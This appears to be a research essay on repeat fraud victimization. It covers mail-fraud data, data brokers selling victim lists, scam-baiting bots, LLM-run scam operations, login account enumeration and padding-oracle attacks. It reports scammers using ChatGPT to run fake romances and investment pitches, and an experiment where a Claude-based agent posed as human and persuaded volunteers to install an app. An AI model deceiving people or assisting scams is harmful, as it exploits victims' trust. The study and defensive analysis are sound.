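People in the bottom row made an average of 59 payments each and together made roughly 60 percent of all payments. Their share of the revenue was almost the same, so they lost more almost entirely because they paid more often, rather than because they sent more each time. An earlier analysis of the seized data, *Older Victims of Mass Marketing Scams* (DeLiema and Langton, 2021), found that the 10,000 most frequent payers had each responded between 82 and 562 times.

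The average payment changed little for sweepstakes victims, who sent $24 the first time, $22 the second time and $25 after the twentieth. Psychic victims sent $20 the first time and $32 the second, and their payments then rose slowly to about $37. The fraudsters seem to have used what they learned mainly to decide whom to write to again, not to raise the price.

On average, 201 days passed between a victim's first payment and the second, but only 20 days between payments after the twentieth. The first average includes everyone who paid at least twice, while the later one includes only the most frequent payers, so the difference doesn't by itself show that individual victims sped up.

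For example, suppose half of repeat victims always pay every 382 days and the other half always pay every 20 days. The first gap averages 201 days. The slow payers would need about 21 years to make 21 payments, which is longer than the databases cover, so only the fast payers remain and the average gap after the twentieth payment is 20 days. This example reproduces both of the real figures, although nobody in it speeds up. Some real victims probably did speed up, but finding out how many would require following the same people from gap to gap.

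Only the psychics consistently asked for dates of birth, supposedly to give a more accurate reading, so the findings on age come from a subset of 960,295 people. According to the National Institute of Justice, which funded the work, the average victim was 61 at the first recorded payment. People in their 80s were about 15 percent of victims but accounted for nearly 30 percent of the losses.

*Aging and Mass Marketing Fraud* (DeLiema, Langton and colleagues, 2023) estimated the risk of another payment, controlling for the number of earlier ones. Victims in their 70s and 80s had a 9 percent higher risk than those in their 50s, and victims in their 20s had a 24 percent lower risk. *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (2024) reports that the odds of falling for several kinds of scam were higher for people in their 60s and 70s than for those in their 50s, but lower for those over 80. Age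 matters, but a 9 percent difference in risk can't explain why some people paid once and others paid 59 times.

### The missing letters

The databases' main limitation is that they record payments but not the letters people ignored. The National Institute of Justice points out that older people may have received more letters. The same may be true of repeat victims of any age. Somebody who responds to one letter in ten with a payment, and gets a letter every 20 days, will pay about every 200 days. If fraudsters start writing every two days, the same person will pay about every 20 days without becoming any more gullible.

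That much mail is plausible. Langton and colleagues interviewed three former victims and two adult children of victims. Most remembered three to five pieces of mail a day, and some remembered up to ten. The grant report also suggests that differences in how often the schemes sent mail may explain why victims of sweepstakes scams paid every 36 days on average, while victims of psychic scams paid every 94 days.

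The victims who had stopped replying said they soon received less mail. One recalled that a scammer gave up after one or two unanswered letters. If that was typical, not replying worked fairly well against fraudsters who had to pay for postage, but the evidence is only a few people's memories.

### Flag and boost

Criminologists use the flag and boost explanations for the same puzzle in burglary and assault. *Victim Careers and "Career Victims"?*, by Farrell, Tseloni and colleagues, gives the technical names: risk heterogeneity for a flag (a lasting trait) and state dependence for a boost (an effect of the first crime). It also explains how the two can combine. Someone may suffer repeated abuse in one relationship because the abuser has learned they can get away with it, which is a boost. If the same person suffers abuse in several relationships, a flag is probably involved too.

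A flag can produce a great deal of repetition by itself, as another made-up example shows. Suppose 5 percent of people pay with probability 0.3 whenever they get a fraudulent letter, the other 95 percent pay with probability 0.01, and nobody ever changes. The average response rate is

0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0245

If a fraudster writes to 10,000 people, 245 of them pay on average, of whom 150 belong to the willing group and 95 to the other. If the fraudster then writes to those 245 again, the response rate is

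(150 × 0.3 + 95 × 0.01) / 245 ≈ 0.188

Someone who has paid once is therefore about 7.7 times as likely as the average person to pay next time, even if paying does not itself make anyone more likely to pay again. Among those who have paid twice, the rate is 29 percent, and after that it levels off at 30 percent. The rate rises because people who paid by chance drop off the list, though a fraudster might think that victims were becoming easier to fool.

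The first two mailings would have produced the same results if everyone had started with a 2.45 percent chance of paying and paying once had raised it to 18.8 percent.

The fraudster doesn't need to know which explanation is right. Suppose each letter costs $1 and each payment brings in $24. Writing to 10,000 strangers loses about $4,120, but each further letter to the 245 people who paid makes an average profit of $3.50, so five more rounds recover the loss and any after that add profit. On these numbers, the fraudster writes to strangers only to build a list of people who pay. The real frauds may have worked similarly, since people who paid once and never again supplied 3 percent of the frauds' revenue.

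The difference matters more to someone trying to protect the victims. Even if replying only shows that a person is willing to pay, and doesn't make them more willing, it leads the fraudster to send them more letters. Hiding replies from the fraudster could therefore still prevent losses.

Evidence from other crimes suggests that both explanations are partly right. Tseloni and Pease (2003), in *Repeat Personal Victimization*, analysed three rounds of interviews from the 1994 US National Crime Victimization Survey. Past victimization still helped predict future victimization after they accounted for people's characteristics and lifestyles, and for similar experiences among members of the same household, so they concluded that some boost was involved. With this method, however, a lasting trait that the model doesn't capture can look like a boost.

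In *It Happened Again*, Snyder and Golladay used another survey to compare one-time and repeat victims of financial fraud, and found some support for boost and less for flag. This seems to conflict with the mail data, though surveys of fraud victims miss people who don't realize or won't admit that someone cheated them.

### Warning the victims

The grant report also describes an experiment on repeat victims. When postal inspectors identify an address that fraudsters use to collect money, they hold the envelopes sent there. Unless the owner can show that the business is honest, the inspectors eventually send the payments back to the victims with a yellow "Return to Sender" sticker and no explanation.

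Langton and colleagues took the return addresses from envelopes that inspectors had intercepted between July 2021 and January 2023. The 16,903 usable entries contained only 2,857 different addresses, or about six envelopes for each. About 2,000 of these addresses (70 percent) also appeared in the four old databases, which ended in 2018. A household picked at random from the well over 100 million in the United States would have had roughly a 1 percent chance of appearing there. This comparison exaggerates the difference a little, because people who pay often are more likely to have a payment intercepted. But many of the same households were evidently still paying fraudsters years after these four businesses had closed.

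The researchers randomly divided the addresses into three groups. The first received only the returned envelope. The second received a letter from the Postal Inspection Service. It warned that the household had written to a suspected fraud and that its details might be on a list that scammers trade, and it explained how to recognize scam mail. The third received the same letter and a series of "Fraud Fighter" mailings about two weeks apart, including a newspaper with a crossword, a brochure about who the scammers are, and a thank-you card. The designers avoided the word "victim" because earlier research suggested that it could make a warning backfire.

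For the next four months, the researchers checked whether the same addresses turned up on newly intercepted payments. The table shows the percentage that did.

| Addresses | No message | One letter | Several mailings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,253 | 28.6% | 26.2% | 23.5% |
| 1,682 in the old databases | 31.6% | 28.6% | 25.6% |
| 297 with several recent payments only | 29.2% | 30.6% | 28.0% |
| 274 with one known payment | 8.9% | 6.5% | 6.5% |

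The series of mailings cut the share of households that paid again by five percentage points. *Calling all fraud fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, reports a p-value of 0.029, so a difference at least this large would arise about 3 percent of the time if the mailings had no effect. The effect of the single letter was small enough to be due to chance.

The grant report gives the relative reduction as 17.9 percent, while *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign* (Langton and DeLiema, 2025) gives it as 22 percent. The 22 percent figure may refer to the odds of paying again, which fell by about 23 percent in the raw numbers.

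This result should be treated with caution. The researchers planned for 10,000 addresses but ended up with less than a quarter of that. The mailings were still going out during the first part of the monitoring period, so the effect may fade. The researchers also dropped every address where mail was undeliverable, and the group that got the most mail lost the most addresses. This probably doesn't explain the result, because the difference would still be about five points if nobody at the dropped addresses had paid again.

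A bigger worry is that the campaign may not have helped the people who lose the most. Among addresses in the old databases, 17.7 percent of those sent no message paid exactly once during the four months, compared with 11.7 percent of those sent several mailings. In both groups, 13.9 percent paid twice or more. The researchers didn't set out to test this, so it is only tentative evidence, but it suggests that the mailings discouraged occasional payers and had little effect on the heaviest payers.

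It is also unclear how many people took in the message. According to the text of the grant report, about 60 percent of those who answered a later survey recalled the letter. But the accompanying table shows that about 60 percent did not recall it and only about a third did.

### What the mail data can distinguish

The follow-up survey provides some of the best evidence for a flag. Of the households in the old databases, 26 percent answered, compared with 19 percent of those with only one known payment. Extra mail can't explain this difference, because the researchers sent everyone the same invitation, with a $2 bill visible through the envelope's window, and the same reminders. Repeat victims seem to be more likely to answer their mail. But filling in a survey is not the same as paying a psychic, and years of corresponding with fraudsters may have created the habit of answering.

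It is also unclear whether loneliness leads to chronic victimization or results from it. Households in the old databases were more likely than new victims to report lacking companionship, and Langton and colleagues note that either is possible. *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that loneliness and having little financial cushion were both associated with more frequent victimization, but it doesn't show which came first.

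The experiment doesn't separate flag from boost, because it changed what the victims knew about fraud. Measuring how much a reply affects fraudsters' behaviour would require changing what the fraudsters know about their victims.

The postal inspectors were already hiding replies from fraudsters, though not as an experiment. When they intercept a payment, the household looks to the fraudster as though it didn't reply. Yet 29 percent of the households that got no message sent another payment within four months, so hiding some of their replies clearly didn't stop fraudulent mail from reaching these people. This isn't very surprising, since most of them had been on lists for years, and the inspectors caught far fewer envelopes whenever a key post at New York's JFK Airport was vacant.

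A more informative study would compare households whose first known payment was intercepted with similar households whose payment got through. If fraudsters then wrote less to the first group, the difference would show how a reply affects a target's later risk. Langton and colleagues didn't make this comparison, and their data don't include the letters each household received.

On balance, the repeat victimization in the mail data is hard to explain without a flag effect, meaning that some households were more susceptible to begin with. The same households kept paying over many years, and they were also unusually likely to answer a letter from somebody who wasn't a fraudster. There may also have been a boost effect, meaning that responding to one fraud made further victimization more likely. This is very plausible because fraudsters and their suppliers are known to have acted on replies,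 though the data can't show how large the effect was.

### How lists are made and sold

The US cases against two marketing companies, KBM and Epsilon, involved lists that did more than record who had paid. KBM ran a shared database called iBehavior, and its clients supplied records of their dealings with customers. Computer models combined these records to predict who was likely to respond to a particular client's letters. According to the charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. KBM Group, LLC* (2021), the database covered more than 100 million households, and KBM's employees arranged for more than a dozen clients they knew to be fraudulent to license names from it.

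The names KBM licensed to fraudsters came partly from other fraudulent clients and partly from legitimate businesses and charities, some of which had many elderly customers. The prosecutors say KBM wanted the fraudsters' records because those records improved its models, which it also used for its honest clients.

KBM supplied one psychic fraud with more than 350,000 names over several years and stopped only after a court ordered the fraud to shut down in November 2014. A few months later, it signed up another client that a broker described as similar. KBM also provided over 100,000 names to a sweepstakes fraud after two managers persuaded the finance department to overlook online complaints that the client was a scam. A general manager wrote, "Who responds to this stuff?? Obviously we have those people," after seeing sample letters from another client.

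KBM agreed to pay a criminal penalty and put $33.5 million into a fund for victims, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. KBM Group, LLC*. In a larger case, Epsilon admitted selling data on more than 30 million consumers to fraudulent schemes, according to the department's *Marketing Company Agrees to Pay $150 Million for Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*. Employees in one unit knowingly sold data to these schemes from 2008 to 2017, even after the authorities had arrested or convicted some of their clients. A jury later convicted two former employees, and by then the compensation program had returned $122 million to more than 200,000 victims, according to the department.

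Lists like these reduce the protection people get from not replying. Someone who has never answered a fraudulent letter can still end up on a list if their purchases resemble those of people who have. An AI system that doesn't reply to attackers is exposed in the same way if it resembles systems already attacked.

There is little evidence about what lists cost. The KBM charges and the Epsilon announcement give numbers of names but no prices. The seized databases give a rough idea of what a name was worth. The average victim paid $251, and the first payment was only $20 to $24, so about $230 came later. But that money was spread over years and sometimes over several frauds, and printing and postage had to come out of it. A buyer would presumably have paid only a small fraction of it for a name, especially if rivals were writing to the same people.

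Direct resale between criminals is even harder to trace, because two fraudsters who swap a file may not leave the emails and invoices that prosecutors can find at companies like KBM. Among the victims in the seized databases, 19 percent appeared in more than one, and those who appeared in all four had paid 85 times on average. This overlap could come from fraudsters sharing lists, from people who answer every letter they get, or from frauds that rent names from the same broker. The best evidence of a trade between frauds is the Runner case, in which the group rented and traded its mailing lists with others.

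### Recovery scams

Fraudsters call going back to earlier victims "reloading", and one of its most common forms is the recovery scam. ConsumerAffairs' *If you have been a scam victim, you’re likely to be targeted* describes how someone offers to get the victim's lost money back, asks for a fee, taxes or legal costs in advance, and disappears once paid. *Why Scammers Target Victims of Previous Fraud for Their Next Score*, from the bank Synovus, warns of fraudsters who pose as law firms and others who pretend to be the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center and claim to have already recovered some of the money.

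This is an unusually clear case of a boost, since a fraudster can only offer to recover money that the victim has already lost. Recovery fraud also makes detailed victim lists more useful. A fraudster selling another sweepstake only needs to know that someone has paid before, but a fake investigator is more convincing if they know which fraud it was and how much the person lost. ConsumerAffairs says that sucker lists often include notes on previous victims as well as names and phone numbers.

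Recovery scams also make honest warnings harder to believe. In the postal experiment, some recipients worried that the inspectors' letter was fake. This worry made up about 4 percent of the reactions reported by people who got one letter and 7 percent of those reported by people who got several mailings.

Nobody knows how common repeat victimization is across all kinds of fraud. ConsumerAffairs notes that the FTC and the FBI don't routinely publish figures on it, partly because many people never report the first fraud or don't connect it with the second. The Postal Inspection Service estimates that 60 to 70 percent of people who pay a mail fraud go on to pay another, which fits the 62 percent in the seized databases. But both figures are for mail fraud, where every letter costs money. Fraudsters who use email or automated calls have less reason to stop contacting people who don't answer,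 so not answering may protect people less.

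## Field experiments on answering, ignoring and baiting fraudsters

Regulators and journalists often advise people not to answer calls from unknown numbers. The usual explanation is that any response, even a "hello", marks the line as live and brings more calls. Researchers can test this more easily for phone calls than for mail fraud, because they can rent thousands of phone lines and choose which ones answer.

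### The robocall experiment

For *Who's Calling?* (2020), Prasad, Bouma-Sims and colleagues monitored up to 66,606 phone lines at North Carolina State University for 11 months. They never advertised the numbers or made calls from them, but received 1,481,201 unsolicited calls, or about one per line every eight days.

The researchers chose 3,000 lines at random. They report leaving calls to these lines unanswered for six weeks and then answering every call for another six. A computer picked up, waited two seconds, played a recording of a woman saying "Hello" and then stayed silent. Average calls per line fell from 0.1027 a day to 0.0944. The p-value was 0.0708, above the 0.01 threshold they had chosen, so they concluded that they had no evidence that answering leads to more calls. In a summary for The Conversation, they went further and wrote that answering "makes no difference".

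The lines appear to have been no busier once they started answering. If the p-value is two-sided, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 17 percent to a rise of less than 1 percent.

It is harder to know whether answering contributed to this. The paper's introduction calls the study randomized, but only the selection of lines was random. All 3,000 switched from unanswered to answered at the same time, so the comparison can't separate the effect of answering from anything else that changed that spring. For example, if robocallers were making 15 percent fewer calls overall by then, a fall of only 8 percent on these lines would mean that answering had attracted extra calls. The researchers could have used their thousands of other unanswered lines as a control group.

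The dates are also inconsistent. The paper says that the test used data from 17 February to 12 April 2019, which is eight weeks rather than twelve. According to an appendix, the lines began answering on 31 March. That leaves six weeks without answering and less than two with it, with a power outage in the middle. Six weeks of answering would have ended around 12 May, so "April" may be a mistake, though the appendix also seems to give 12 April.

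Another problem is that the system left calls unanswered by rejecting them. According to the paper, it did this on any line that wasn't recording, and some callers' software responded by trying again. The researchers removed repeat calls made within 30 seconds, but any later retries would have inflated the count for the unanswered weeks only, which could hide a real increase after the lines began to answer.

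Even six weeks might be too short to show an effect, since a list of live numbers takes time to compile and sell. In the mail fraud records, an average of 201 days passed between a victim's first and second payments. The 3,000 lines kept answering until February 2020, and the average number of calls per line across the whole system stayed flat. But these lines eventually made up less than 5 percent of the total, so calls to them could have doubled without much effect on the average. Comparing calls to the answered and unanswered lines over those ten months would be a much better test than the paper's.

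### Why a "hello" may be worth so little

If the result is right and answering doesn't lead to more calls, that is compatible with the heavy repeat victimization among people who paid mail frauds, because fraudsters learn much less from an answered call than from a payment. If half of all lines are answered, knowing that a particular line is answered can at most double the chance that it leads to a victim. Payments are much rarer, so they are a much stronger sign.

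Robocallers also have little need to remember who answered. *Using chatbots against voice spam* (Sahin, Relieu and Francillon, 2017) explains that some dialling equipment can check whether a person or a machine has picked up, and puts the cost of an automated call at about 4 cents. A caller can therefore call again to find out whether someone will answer, without relying on past records. An overseas call centre costs 15 to 20 cents a minute, so callers have more reason to be selective about whom they connect to a human, as in Herley's model.

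The recording also gave fraudsters very little encouragement. The system never pressed 1 or gave a name, actions that would have moved a person up the FTC attorney's pyramid. The experiment therefore tests only the effect of picking up, not the effect of engaging with the caller or paying.

The number of calls also doesn't measure how dangerous they are. If a fraudster replaced five recorded messages with one call from a persuasive human, the drop in calls would make the phone line appear safer.

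Some callers may keep lists of live lines anyway. Almost half of the answered calls lasted less than a second, so the caller probably hung up before the "hello". Prasad and colleagues suggest that these callers were checking which numbers were active, perhaps to compile a "hit list". The largest campaign they identified made 6,055 calls to only about 1,200 lines, and they thought it might have been returning to lines that had answered before. But from December 2019 the researchers also answered calls to 2,949 lines chosen because each already got at least one call a day, which would make repeat calls look more common than they are. They reason that few campaigns can be targeting lines that answer, because the experiment showed no increase in calls. They still recommend caution in answering unsolicited calls.

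### Unsubscribing from spam and replying to scammers

People who receive spam face a similar choice about whether to click "unsubscribe". In 2002, the FTC and its state and Canadian partners used dummy accounts to send removal requests in response to more than 200 spam emails that offered to take recipients off a mailing list. Most requests never arrived because the vast majority of the addresses were invalid. The FTC's *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on "Unsolicited Commercial Email"* (2003) describes two court cases in which consumers' requests bounced in the same way.

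This shows that many of the offers were false, but gives little evidence of what happens when a request gets through. It also suggests that these spammers weren't using the requests to find live addresses, since they couldn't receive the requests.

Other unsubscribe systems worked and seem to have caused trouble. Datamation's *Can you trust a major corporation to keep your e-mail address* reports on LashBack, a company that submits test addresses to unsubscribe systems and watches what arrives. One test address received more than two dozen spam messages, including an obvious Nigerian fraud. A spokesman for Kraft Foods, whose Gevalia brand was involved, said the company posted its list of unsubscribed addresses on a secure site for its marketing affiliates. Such a list is meant to stop emails, but anyone who misuses it gets working addresses. This one case doesn't show how often such lists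 leak.

Some better evidence comes from researchers who replied to scammers. Bajaj and Edwards (2023), in *Automatic Scam-Baiting Using ChatGPT*, contacted 819 known scam addresses over four weeks. In that time, 62 scammers they hadn't contacted also wrote to their server. They think this happened because the researchers' own addresses had ended up on a "sucker's list".

This is plausible, because the software generates a new email address for every conversation, which a stranger would be unlikely to guess. But Chen, Wang and Edwards, who developed the software, point out in *Active Countermeasures for Email Fraud* (2022) that one scammer commonly uses several accounts and pretends they belong to different people. Some of the 62 newcomers may therefore have been scammers the server was already exchanging emails with. The addresses they wrote to could show which conversations they came from,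 but Bajaj and Edwards left these messages out of their analysis. A more direct test would use inboxes that already receive scam emails, reply from a random half of them, and count how many new scammers write to each half.

I'm not aware of a comparable experiment on text messages, but former workers have described what some scammers do with replies.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations, which befriend people online and then steer them into fake investments. Most were low-level workers, many of them victims of human trafficking. These workers sent "wrong number" texts or approached people on social media, and asked anyone who replied about their age, job, family, hobbies and investment experience. Their team then decided whether to continue.

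The operations dropped people who had little money, replied infrequently or kept expressing doubts. Silence therefore seems to work against these scammers, at least in the current conversation, because each one takes up weeks of somebody's time. The interviews don't show whether the number then goes to someone else.

### Wasting fraudsters' time

Scam-baiters reply to fraudsters while pretending to be victims. They hope to take up time that the fraudsters would otherwise spend on real victims.

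One of the simplest automated baiters is Lenny, a phone bot that imitates an old man. Lenny has 16 recorded lines and can't understand speech. It waits for the caller to pause for about a second and a half, then plays the next line, returning to the fifth after the last one. Calls in 487 published recordings lasted nearly ten minutes on average, and a call of that length would cost an overseas call centre $1.50 to $2. Sahin and colleagues found that callers clearly recognized Lenny as a bot in only 5 percent of the calls they studied.

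These recordings probably make Lenny seem more effective than it usually is, because the server's owner chose which ones to publish. In a log of 19,402 calls, 78 percent lasted less than two minutes, though many of those were failed transfers or calls that the caller's dialling equipment had abandoned. According to Kaspersky, a security company, two of the researchers said in a later talk that telemarketers usually stayed on the line for about 12 minutes and scammers for about 7.

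Email baiting is slower. Chen and colleagues built a server that collected scam emails from public websites and randomly assigned each sender to one of three automatic repliers. About 15 percent of the replies got a response, and only 42 percent of the resulting conversations were mainly with a human. Prewritten templates were best at starting conversations, while a small language model trained on a wide range of emails was best at prolonging them. The model's longest conversation lasted 23 rounds, during which the scammer switched from promising an inheritance to trying to get the fictional victim's plane ticket.

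In a second experiment, two servers emailed the same 374 scammers. The first got replies from 62 and the second from 57, with 27 scammers replying to both. Those who answered the first server were more than four times as likely to answer the second as those who ignored it (44 percent against 10 percent). This resembles repeat victimization, with scammers as the targets. A flag, meaning a difference between scammers that existed before the first contact, is probably enough to explain it, since some scammers read their email and others had presumably abandoned the account.

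Bajaj and Edwards used the same software to compare two versions of ChatGPT with the templates. One version had instructions to act gullible and ask questions, while the other had short instructions and examples of human scam-baiting. They used each of the three methods on a third of the 819 scammers.

| Reply method | Scammers who replied | Average replies per conversation | Average time from first reply to last |
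|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT told to act gullible | 34% | 5.4 | 2.8 days |
| ChatGPT shown examples | 32% | 3.6 | 1.4 days |
| Templates | 27% | 3.8 | 1.3 days |

The first version did best on every measure, but its advantage over templates in getting a reply could be due to chance. If the two methods were equally good, a gap that large would still appear about 6 percent of the time. The templates did far better than in the earlier study, where they started conversations with about 7 percent of scammers. Something besides the replies must have changed between the two studies, so comparing their results directly is risky.

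The last column also overstates how much time the scammers lost. Someone who sends five emails over three days may have spent less than an hour on them.

*Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) evaluated a baiting system designed to find the accounts that scammers use to collect money. Over five months, the system wrote to 2,638 scam addresses, and 49 percent replied. These conversations averaged 13 messages over about ten and a half days, and one lasted 139 days. In 466 cases, or 18 percent of all attempts, the scammer revealed an account. The paper gives the success rate among scammers who replied as 32 percent, but its counts imply 36 percent. Half of the disclosures came within 3.3 days.

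Losing a bank account may hurt a scammer more than losing an hour, because money mules are hard to recruit. The system's operators passed the account details to financial institutions, but Siadati and colleagues don't report how many accounts the banks closed. None of these trials measured whether real victims lost less money, though reducing those losses is the main reason to bait scammers.

The trials also show that scammers who have had a few replies don't give up as soon as the replies stop. Bajaj and Edwards stopped answering after four weeks but kept the inbox open for another week, and received 56 more messages. Fraudsters who use postal mail may give up sooner because letters cost more than emails.

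### Do fraudsters learn to spot the bait?

Some scammers check whether they are talking to a bot. One asked Bajaj and Edwards' system to resend the first email it had received. The system couldn't, because the researchers gave ChatGPT only the latest message. At other times, the system's replies identified it as an AI language model. Some scammers then left, but others carried on, and one insisted that AI language models did not exist and told the supposed victim to stop being funny.

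That was in 2023, and scammers are probably harder to fool now. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes how much more a fake victim needs to be convincing in long investment scams. Its system, CHATTERBOX, has 37 personas with jobs, families, daily routines and computer-generated selfies. According to the paper, fraudsters invest effort only after early questions have shown that the person has a consistent identity, a plausible life and some weakness to exploit, such as loneliness. These questions help fraudsters find profitable victims, and they also filter out carelessly built bots.

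In one 28-day conversation, the scammer spent five days asking about the persona's age and work before suggesting a move to WhatsApp. The scammer then brought up Bitcoin, and on day 12 pressed the persona to install a trading app. The scammer wrote "I'm very worried about you" when the system stopped cooperating.

*Anansi* (2026) describes a system that replies to job scammers by text message, WhatsApp and Telegram. Its developers monitor all the conversations, and a human takes over if the model's answers start to look artificial. This makes the system more convincing, but it requires some of the labour that automation was supposed to save.

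There is less evidence that scammers as a group are learning to avoid bait. The share who replied rose from 15 percent in the first email trial to 35 percent in the second and 49 percent in the third, but it should have fallen if many scammers were screening for bait. The rise doesn't rule out learning, because the language models improved over this period and the trials used different lists of scammers. A better test would be to bait the same scammers repeatedly for months and see whether they became harder to fool.

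Chen and colleagues worry that large-scale baiting would teach scammers to detect it. They suggest that scammers might fingerprint bots by finding messages that make them reply differently from humans. Siadati and colleagues found that their system often asked for bank details in almost the same words, and warn that overusing templates may lead to early detection.

### Scams run by language models

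Fraudsters are automating their side of the conversation too. Schneier on Security's post *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (August 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT for fake romances, investment advice, gambling offers and police fines. The account shows that one group can run several kinds of scam at once, but gives no figures for what the conversations cost or how many people paid.

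OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes an earlier group whose members often pasted what appeared to be targets' messages into ChatGPT and asked it to continue the conversation in the voice of a fake investment expert. Most scammers used the model for simpler jobs such as translation, and OpenAI says that all the scam operations it banned that year used AI mainly to increase scale and efficiency.

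Gressel and colleagues heard much the same from insiders. All 34 people they interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, typically to translate messages, polish their tone or draft replies. None described a scam that ran from start to finish without humans.

To test whether a model could build trust on its own, the researchers ran a week-long experiment with 22 volunteers. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, believing both were human. One was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent added typos, delayed its answers by a few minutes and went offline at night. On the seventh day, both partners asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

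The AI agent persuaded 46 percent of the volunteers (about ten people), compared with 18 percent (about four) for the humans. Volunteers also reported trusting the AI agent more (p = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages.

The gap in compliance is large, but the sample is very small. Depending on how many volunteers installed both apps, the p-value for this difference could be from 0.03 to 0.18. The human partners also recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, so some volunteers may have preferred one app to the other. The human partners were university staff doing this as part of their job, and Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and would probably do better.

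The experiment shows that a model from early 2025 could build enough trust over a week to get a small favour. It didn't measure how many strangers would reply to an AI scammer's first message, or how many would eventually send money. Newer models are much more capable, so the result probably understates what scammers could do with AI today.

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. Squire's simulated scams were cheap, but a romance scam can involve weeks of daily messages, and the syndicates already have large numbers of workers whom they pay little or nothing. The interviews ended in 2025, and the researchers expected falling prices to make automation more attractive.

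Cheaper conversations would affect the early stages of the business more than the last one. In one division of about 300 people, 87 percent of the staff worked on finding targets and building trust. Once a target trusted them, they handed the conversation to senior specialists, who persuaded the person to invest. Insiders considered this last stage too important to leave to a machine. If syndicates automate only the earlier stages, they could afford to keep talking to people they now drop for replying slowly or seeming doubtful. They would still need to choose which of those people were worth a specialist's time, and the replies would help them decide.

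## Uniform error messages in login systems and cryptography

Attackers have also learned from the replies of ordinary computer systems for decades, and designers have often responded by making every error message the same. The history of login pages and encrypted connections therefore shows how well uniform replies work.

### Which accounts exist

Many login pages used to show one message for an unknown username and another for a wrong password, so anyone could enter a list of email addresses and learn which ones had accounts. Security researchers call this account enumeration.

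Suppose an attacker has a million email addresses, 20,000 of which have accounts at a shop, and wants to try ten common passwords on each account. If the shop's error messages don't reveal which addresses have accounts, this takes ten million attempts. If they do, the attacker can drop the other 980,000 addresses after one attempt each, and needs only about 1.2 million attempts in total.

A list of a service's customers is useful to attackers even without passwords. *Know their Customers* (Maceiras, Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues, 2024) found that people were more susceptible to phishing emails that impersonated services where they had an account. People may also want to keep the existence of some accounts private, such as one on a dating site.

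The usual way to hide whether an account exists is to give a uniform reply at login, such as "incorrect username or password", but other pages often still reveal it. Hasegawa, Watanabe and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing the Privacy Threat to Identify Existence of a Target's Account*, tested 87 services in 2018. On their websites, 71.3 percent gave uniform replies at login, 35.6 percent when someone asked to reset a password, and only 3.4 percent when someone tried to register. Only Craigslist gave uniform replies in all three cases. The other 61 services with uniform login replies still let an attacker learn whether an account existed through password reset, registration or both.

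More recent studies have found similar results. Maceiras and colleagues could enumerate accounts on 93.7 percent of 63 popular services. For a master's thesis, *Account Existence Leaks in Estonian Online Services*, Eesmaa (2025) tested 55 services and found at least one leak in each. Eesmaa reported the leaks to the companies and followed up with formal requests under EU data protection law, after which 15 services fixed them completely.

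Part of the problem may be that advice to developers focuses on the wording of the login error. *Make Them Change it Every Week!* (2023), a study of online guidance about authentication, found 13 documents that recommended generic error messages and only one that told developers not to disclose whether an account exists.

Login errors with identical wording can still arrive at different speeds, which can reveal whether an account exists. Well-designed sites check passwords with a deliberately slow calculation to hinder anyone who steals the password database. If the server skips this calculation when the account doesn't exist, the error arrives sooner. Eesmaa recommends that servers do a dummy calculation in that case.

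Usernames can also leak through parts of a site other than its error messages. *SCANTRAP* (2023) lists seven ways to find usernames on a site that runs WordPress, a popular publishing system, including news feeds and the links to an author's posts. Blocking all seven makes authors less visible and restricts other applications that interact with the site.

For password resets and registrations, Eesmaa recommends a design that avoids most of these problems. The server immediately responds to every request with an instruction to check email, and only then looks up the address. Honest users still find out whether an account exists and what to do next, but from an email that strangers can't read. The public reply can't depend on whether an account exists, because the server sends it before the lookup, and a programmer who changes the page later is unlikely to bring the leak back by accident. This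 design doesn't work for usernames that people choose themselves, since the site has to show them when a name is taken.

Other services reveal accounts on purpose. A messaging app is more convenient if it shows which of your contacts already use it. According to *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025), researchers in 2012 checked ten million US phone numbers and found 21,095 WhatsApp accounts in two and a half hours. The 2025 study found three billion accounts. An operator can limit how many numbers one person may look up, but this doesn't stop a suspicious partner who wants to check only one.

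### How yes-or-no answers give away a secret

In cryptography, an oracle is a system that answers one question about a secret as often as an attacker asks. The answer can reveal as little as whether a message was well formed.

*Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (Bleichenbacher, 1998) showed how to exploit such an oracle in SSL, the protocol that then protected web traffic. A browser encrypted a secret with the website's public key, and only the server could decrypt it. The decrypted message had to begin with two particular bytes, and some servers returned a distinctive error if it didn't.

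An attacker who has recorded a secret encrypted with RSA can't read it, but can multiply the hidden number by a chosen amount without decrypting it. The attacker sends the altered message to the server and learns from the reply whether it is well formed. If it is, the multiplied number must lie in a certain range, which narrows down the original. After enough replies, only one possibility is left.

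Bleichenbacher estimated that this would take about a million queries for a 1,024-bit key, and his tests took between 300,000 and 2 million. By his formula, the first three "yes" answers take around 364,000 queries each. The next thousand or so take only about 11 each, because by then the attacker knows enough to choose messages that are likely to pass. Attackers who refine an attack this way may therefore progress slowly for a long time and then finish quickly.

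Bleichenbacher thought the format should change, and warned that detailed error messages and timing differences could each create an oracle. The designers of TLS, the successor to SSL, kept the format for compatibility and tried to hide whether a message was correctly formatted. A server that received a malformed message was supposed to continue with a random number in place of the secret, so that the connection would fail later in the same way as any other failed connection.

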